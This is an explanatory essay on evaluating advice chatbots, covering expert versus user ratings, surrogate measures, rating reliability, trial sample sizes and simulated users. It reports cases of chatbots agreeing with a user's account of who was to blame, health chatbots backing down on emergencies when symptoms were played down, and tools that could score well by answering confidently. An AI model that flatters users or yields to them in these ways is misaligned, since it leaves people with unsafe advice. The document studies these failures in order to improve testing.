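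Two researchers checked 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources, and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. For example, all four chatbots sometimes recommended a VPN to people whose phones might already have spyware on them. A VPN hides a device's internet address but doesn't stop spyware. Many answers also left out the warning that cutting off an abuser's access can provoke them.

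The researchers then recruited 114 people who had experienced such abuse. Each person read five questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and rated how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the answers that experts had found faultless and the flawed ones.

This evidence is limited. Only 22 answers were faultless, so roughly 70 of the 570 ratings concerned them. The participants also agreed poorly with one another and were judging advice on somebody else's problem. Survivors could have a modest preference for better answers that this study was too small to detect.

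Of the four chatbots, Aimee gave the advice that participants felt most confident about following and found easiest to follow. Yet the experts had judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share of the four, and 88% incomplete. The two groups agreed about Ruth. The experts found inaccuracies in more of its answers than in any other chatbot's, and participants gave it the lowest confidence ratings. But participants may have marked Ruth down for the length of its answers. It began every answer with a standard introduction, and 41 of the 71 comments about overwhelming advice concerned Ruth.

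The survivors also noticed problems that experts could easily miss. They mentioned the fear of making the abuse worse 72 times and the cost of following the advice 43 times. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard while a spouse was paying the bills, and that it might start an argument. Prakash and colleagues had deliberately left it to the survivors to judge whether people could follow the advice. Experts are better placed to judge whether the advice would work, so neither group's ratings can replace the other's.

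### What users' ratings reflect

Lay raters can miss a fault even when told what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. They told it to write as a friend, as a therapist or with no particular role. Replies written as a friend more often agreed with the poster's account of who was to blame, and offered fewer other perspectives on the situation.

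The researchers asked 94 members of the public to look for this agreement in a sample of replies. By majority vote, these lay raters identified only 18 of 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Agreement isn't always a mistake, since the writer may have been treated badly. The study concerned emotional support, not professional advice, but people in legal disputes may also want to hear that they are right, and might well give a high rating to a reply that encouraged them to pursue a hopeless case.

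Ratings also depend on what people expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six language models after showing them a page that described it accurately, or as better or worse than it was. The participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The quality of their work depended on which model they had, and the description made no significant difference. How much their opinion of the model changed during the session depended on whether it had met their expectations, and was not clearly related to the quality of their work.

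None of those tasks involved advice, but the result suggests another way to read the GOV.UK figures. Users told the Government Digital Service that the app version felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, and low expectations may have raised its ratings. Expectations have probably risen since 2023 as more people have become used to good chatbots, which could keep satisfaction flat while the answers improve. Trust in the organisation matters too. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reports that some users in the 2023 pilot dismissed the risk of errors because they associated the GOV.UK name with reliability.

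User satisfaction, like an expert's rating, is a surrogate measure. It is worth measuring because people who dislike a system will stop using it, and people who find it overwhelming may not act on its advice. But users can't mark a chatbot down for an omission they never notice, and they may rate it poorly for giving them accurate bad news.

### When a rating can replace an outcome

Medical researchers often use surrogate measures because the outcomes they care about take years to appear. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is safe to use only if it captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received shouldn't improve their prediction of the outcome.

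A surrogate that correlates with an outcome may still fail to predict how a treatment affects that outcome. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. The drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of irregular beats didn't measure.

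For advisory systems, Prentice's condition means that two answers with the same expert rating should serve users equally well, whichever system wrote them. It is easy to see how this could fail. In a hypothetical comparison, experts approve 90% of system A's answers and 80% of system B's. System A writes long answers, and half of its users act on the approved ones. System B puts the main step first, and 70% of its users act on the approved ones. If nobody succeeds without an approved answer, the success rates are

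A: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

B: 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

Within each system, people who get an approved answer do better than people who don't, so the ratings do predict success. But the system that experts rate highest is not the one whose users do best. If the experts had also rated whether users would act on the answer, the system with the best user results might have ranked first, but only if the experts could judge that accurately.

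In the Penda trial in Nairobi, experts preferred the work of clinicians who had the AI tool, but patients did not clearly fare better. The trial had too few treatment failures to determine whether the ratings met Prentice's condition. Testing the condition properly requires data on many outcomes, and a researcher who has those data hardly needs expert ratings as a surrogate for that system. The ratings would be more useful for evaluating later systems, if the same relationship between ratings and outcomes held for them.

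### How unreliable ratings hide a relationship

Some of the weak links between expert and user ratings may be a result of noise. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the people who happened to rate them. It runs from 0 to 1. When two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them looks weaker than it is:

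observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between answer quality and users' results is 0.6, the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of users' results has a reliability of 0.8, then researchers will on average observe

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.38

A reliability of 0.5 is not unusually low for experts, given how often MYCIN's judges and Penda's reviewers disagreed. Lay raters can be much less reliable. Chi and colleagues measured agreement on whether a reply endorsed the writer's view, and found 0.08 for individual lay raters and 0.40 for trained raters. These are different statistics, but if both are treated as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.11. A study would need about 50 answers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38, but nearly 700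 to detect one of 0.11.

Averaging over several raters makes ratings much more reliable. If one lay rater has a reliability of 0.08, the average of 20 has a reliability of about 0.63. Prakash and colleagues had only three or four ratings per answer, which is another reason not to conclude from their study that survivors can't recognise good advice. Morabito and colleagues could also have missed a modest link between quality and opinion, because they had GPT-5 score the quality of people's work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters.

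However, noise does not explain every weak correlation. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If experts and users both favour long, sympathetic answers, their ratings will rise together even when length and sympathy do not improve the outcome, and the observed correlation will be too high. Noise also largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of answers, so it could explain the drop in feedback on AI Answers only if very few people had left any.

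### When every system scores above 90%

Expert ratings also become less useful for choosing between systems as the systems improve and their accuracy scores converge. A narrower spread of scores weakens their correlation with users' results. Suppose the accuracy of a mixed group of old and new systems has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.6 with users' results. Among only the best systems, the standard deviation might be 3 points. If accuracy matters just as much to users as before, and everything else varies as much as before, the correlation among the best systems drops to about 0.15.

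The trials of AI Answers show how little further gains in accuracy can add to users' success. If 60% of users act on an accurate answer, raising accuracy from 94% to 96.7% raises the success rate from 56.4% to 58.0%. Raising the share who act from 60% to 65% at 94% accuracy would raise it to 61.1%. A layout change that made people notice a clarifying question could therefore easily raise the success rate more than all the improvement in accuracy over the three trials.

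Sampling error also makes it hard to compare systems with similar expert scores. If experts mark 1,000 answers from each of two systems and both are about 95% accurate, the margin of error for the difference is nearly two percentage points. A buyer who chooses a system with 95.5% over one with 94.5% may therefore be relying on a difference due to chance. A stricter grade can separate systems better. In Canada, the share of answers graded "golden" rose by 14.5 points, while ordinary accuracy rose by one point.

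## Tests that can reveal the gap before release

When several systems all score above 90% with experts, a developer who wants to know which will serve the public best has to test them with the public. MYCIN's developers had a place for such tests in the nine stages of development they set out in *The Problem of Evaluation*:

1. Design the system and state its long-range goals.
2. Build a prototype to show that the idea can work.
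3. Try informal test cases and refine the program.
4. Formally evaluate the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally evaluate whether its intended users accept it.
6. Run it for an extended period in a trial setting.
7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Adapt it for wide distribution.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance.

Expert judgement belongs to the fourth stage. Many systems never got past the third stage, and the developers knew of "essentially no expert systems" that anyone had formally assessed at the fifth. They also advised teams to decide at the first stage how to measure success, which stops them from choosing a flattering measure later.

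The order was meant to help testers find the cause of a failure. The developers reasoned that if experts had approved a program's decisions and users then rejected it, the cause had to be something else, such as its wording or the terminal. That reasoning holds only if users bring the program the same kind of cases that the experts judged. A patient who leaves out important facts may get bad advice that no expert saw. Acceptance is also a weak test for lay users, who may like bad advice, so for them the fifth stage should measure decisions as well as acceptance.

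### Current guidance

Three newer sets of guidance cover parts of this sequence. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers early, small-scale use of medical AI in live care, which roughly corresponds to MYCIN's fifth and sixth stages. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and it treats a system's users as study participants alongside the patients. A comparison group is optional at this stage. The guideline has no item on users' trust, although trust affects uptake, because the panel that wrote it knew of no accepted way to measure trust.

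CHART is a checklist of 12 items, with 39 parts, for studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) found that fewer than 40% of the 137 early studies it reviewed reported basics such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. An accompanying diagram records how many prompts came from investigators, clinicians and patients, and whether members of the public evaluated the answers. The diagram therefore shows when a study involved no lay users, but such a study can still comply fully with the checklist.

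For government chatbots, the main American guidance comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) has 20 recommendations, including periodic user testing, evaluation by outside researchers, a way for users to report errors and a dated written record of each conversation.

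Agencies judge their automated legal guidance tools mainly by users' satisfaction and by how often the tool replies "I don't know", according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025). A tool can do well on the second measure by answering confidently even where the law is unclear. Leigh Osofsky and Joshua Blank, whose research the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) commissioned, want agencies to test legal accuracy as well. They also proposed relief from penalties for people misled by automated guidance, but ACUS asks agencies only to consider it.

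None of this guidance requires a developer to test a system with lay users before release. DECIDE-AI and CHART cover what researchers report, and ACUS can only make recommendations. Usability testing is a normal part of approving a new medical device, but companies don't usually sell general chatbots as medical devices.

### What each design can find

Four designs can reveal some or all of the gap:

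| Design | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts mark a random sample of real questions | Unrepresentative cases, unfamiliar wording, unanswered questions | What people do with the answers | About 385 marked questions |
| Lay people use the system on set cases, alongside a control group | Missing facts, poor uptake | Problems outside the chosen cases | About 780 participants |
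| Staged release with a random comparison group | Losses at every step, including results | Rare or slow harms | Often thousands of users, over weeks or months |
| Simulated users | Failures that emerge in long conversations | How real people would react | Computing, plus a check against people |

### Marking real questions

Before release, experts can mark a new system's answers to real questions from the public. A tax office, for example, could use a random sample of questions from its phone line or old chatbot. This removes most of the error that comes from invented cases and professional wording. It can't show how a conversation would continue, because the people who asked aren't there to reply, but a small pilot can.

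The number of questions depends on the precision required. For an accuracy near 90%, with a margin of error of three percentage points either way, it is

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 385

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If each question takes ten minutes to mark, one specialist needs about 64 hours. A second specialist should mark some of the same questions, to show how far the result depends on who did the marking.

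The sample has to come from every question people asked, including those the system declined or a filter blocked, so that reviewers can judge whether each refusal was sensible. The Canadian and British pilots show how much an accuracy figure can leave out when it covers only some of the questions.

A sample of this size has only about a 32% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, so testers also need high-risk questions to find rare, dangerous errors.

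### Testing people's decisions

A controlled test like the Oxford trial measures what lay people decide with the system and without it. About 43% of the responses in that trial had the right disposition. To detect a rise from 43% to 53%, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.10² ≈ 388

or about 390 people. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Halving the difference to five points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 1,550 people per group.

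Testing with 780 people is cheap by the standards of software development. At the £2.25 each that the Oxford participants received, payments would total £1,755, though recruitment fees and researchers' time would add a good deal. Writing the cases is harder. If all 780 people work on the same ten cases, the result is weak evidence of how people would do on other cases, so it is better to use 100 cases with about eight people on each.

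A third group can show where the loss occurs. Its members read the answer the system gave to the complete case, without talking to the system. Suppose the system alone is right 90% of the time, people who read its answers decide correctly 65% of the time, and people who chat with it decide correctly 50% of the time. People's failure to make good use of the answers then accounts for 25 points of the gap, and the conversation accounts for the other 15. A developer with those figures would work first on how the answers present the main advice.

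### Staged release

In a staged release, a randomly chosen part of the public gets the system first and the rest get it later. Of the four designs, only this one can follow people with their own problems through to the result. Widening access without a comparison group is much less informative, because the topics people ask about may change at the same time, as they did with Canada's AI Answers.

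The difficulty is that many people ignore what they are offered. If a system improves users' decisions by ten points but only one person in five tries it, the difference between the two groups shrinks to two points:

0.20 × 10 = 2

Detecting a rise from 43% to 45% takes about 9,700 people per group, roughly 25 times as many as before. A tax authority could easily find that many, but a legal aid charity probably couldn't and would do better with a controlled test.

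### Speed and delay

The Oxford trial took no more than three months to collect its data. It was published about 16 months later, by which time developers may have replaced the models it tested, but a company can act on its own results without waiting for a journal.

Repeating a test is also easier than designing one. After a major update, a developer can reuse the cases and the scoring with new participants. Once the system is in use, the developer can keep a random half of users on the old version for a few weeks and give the other half the new one. Small updates may need only the old test cases and a fresh sample of live questions.

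A more serious objection is that testing delays the release of a useful tool. Suppose 10,000 people a month would use a system that raises correct decisions from 43% to 53%. Each month of delay then means 1,000 fewer correct decisions. But if the system lowers the rate by ten points, each month of delay prevents 1,000 wrong ones. The developer doesn't know before the test whether the system helps or harms, and the Oxford result shows that high accuracy on complete cases isn't enough to tell.

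Staged release reduces the drawback of delaying a tool for testing, since some people get it at once and the others keep their usual help. That help increasingly includes general chatbots, so holding back a court's or a clinic's own tool doesn't keep people away from AI advice. This strengthens the case for a short test over a long one. It also means an official tool has to do better than a general chatbot, or it has little to offer.

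### Have simulated users become good enough?

Testing with simulated users is faster and cheaper than any test with people. In the Oxford trial, however, simulated users did better than real participants, and their results did not predict well which cases people would find hard. Newer studies use better models, but most are about customer service rather than professional advice.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Both played customers who wanted to change a flight or return a purchase. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than people and gave more information at the start. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't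 reliably more realistic. Telling one simulator how people behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) used 483 of the human conversations from this research to test newer simulators. People's success rate was 61%. The best simulator running on GPT-5.4 Mini came within five points of that rate, and the best on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite came within 12. Sounding human didn't guarantee a realistic success rate. On GPT-5.4 Mini, the simulator with the most natural style was off by 22 points, while one with no personality instructions was off by nine.

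Matching the average is also easier than predicting individual conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller scored how well each simulator reproduced the success or failure of particular conversations. Random guesses with the right overall success rate would score about 0.50, and the best simulator scored 0.62. Two people given the same task would often differ too, so 1.00 isn't a realistic target.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show how an average can hide errors that cancel out. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which simulated users had succeeded half the time overall. American participants had a similar overall success rate of 45.2%. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated users had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first difference may be an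 artefact, since a task may fail in all five simulated runs through bad luck, but this can't explain the second difference.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Simulating only one standard user would not have revealed this. If the same happens with advice, simulation may be least reliable for people who already have the most trouble getting help.

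How a user responds to a mistake matters even more for advice. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations and had recent models write the user's next message. When the chatbot had agreed with a user's false belief, real users who replied disputed its answer 12.2% of the time, while a simulator running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna did so 58.1% of the time. The simulator sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated patient like this would catch bad advice that a real patient would accept, so the system would seem safer than it is. AI models did all the labelling, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some other simulators responded to disagreement more as people do, though most of them still disputed too much, and Huang concludes that each simulator needs to be checked separately.

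Such checks can fail. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users working with AI agents on software and design projects. Three existing methods of checking simulators each caught only five or six. They also gave higher combined scores to simulated users told to approve broken work. The researchers' method caught all ten, but they had designed both the method and the faults. When they used it to compare six simulators, none came first on all three of its levels.

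Health researchers often rely on ratings instead. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated their realism. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students rated 100 simulated conversations about health misinformation. These ratings are surrogate measures too, because a convincing simulated patient may still make different decisions from a real one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a more demanding design, training assistants with different simulators and then testing the assistants with people.

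Simulated patients could at least open a conversation more realistically. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers used 10,965 real health conversations to set how much simulated lay users reveal in a first message. They did this to produce training data, so it isn't evidence that such users would predict people's decisions.

Simulation is already useful for finding faults. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya with simulated users modelled on each service's own users. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes backed down when the user played down the symptoms. One agreed that reduced movement by a baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal". Staff of the company behind the testing framework co-wrote the study, but one such conversation is enough to show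 a developer that something needs fixing. The number of simulated failures is a poor guide to how often real patients would meet one, because the testers deliberately included difficult behaviour.

To estimate success rates, Zhou, Sun and their colleagues recommend simulating users on many tasks, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard ones. Suppose simulated users decide correctly in 70% of 5,000 cases. On 400 of those cases, they are right 69% of the time and people 52%. Subtracting the 17-point difference from 70% gives an estimate of 53% for people on all 5,000 cases. But this estimate is more precise than the 52% from people alone only if simulated and real users tend to succeed on the same cases. With agreement as weak as Kantharuban and Mueller found, simulation would add cases without reducing the number of people a developer needs to recruit.
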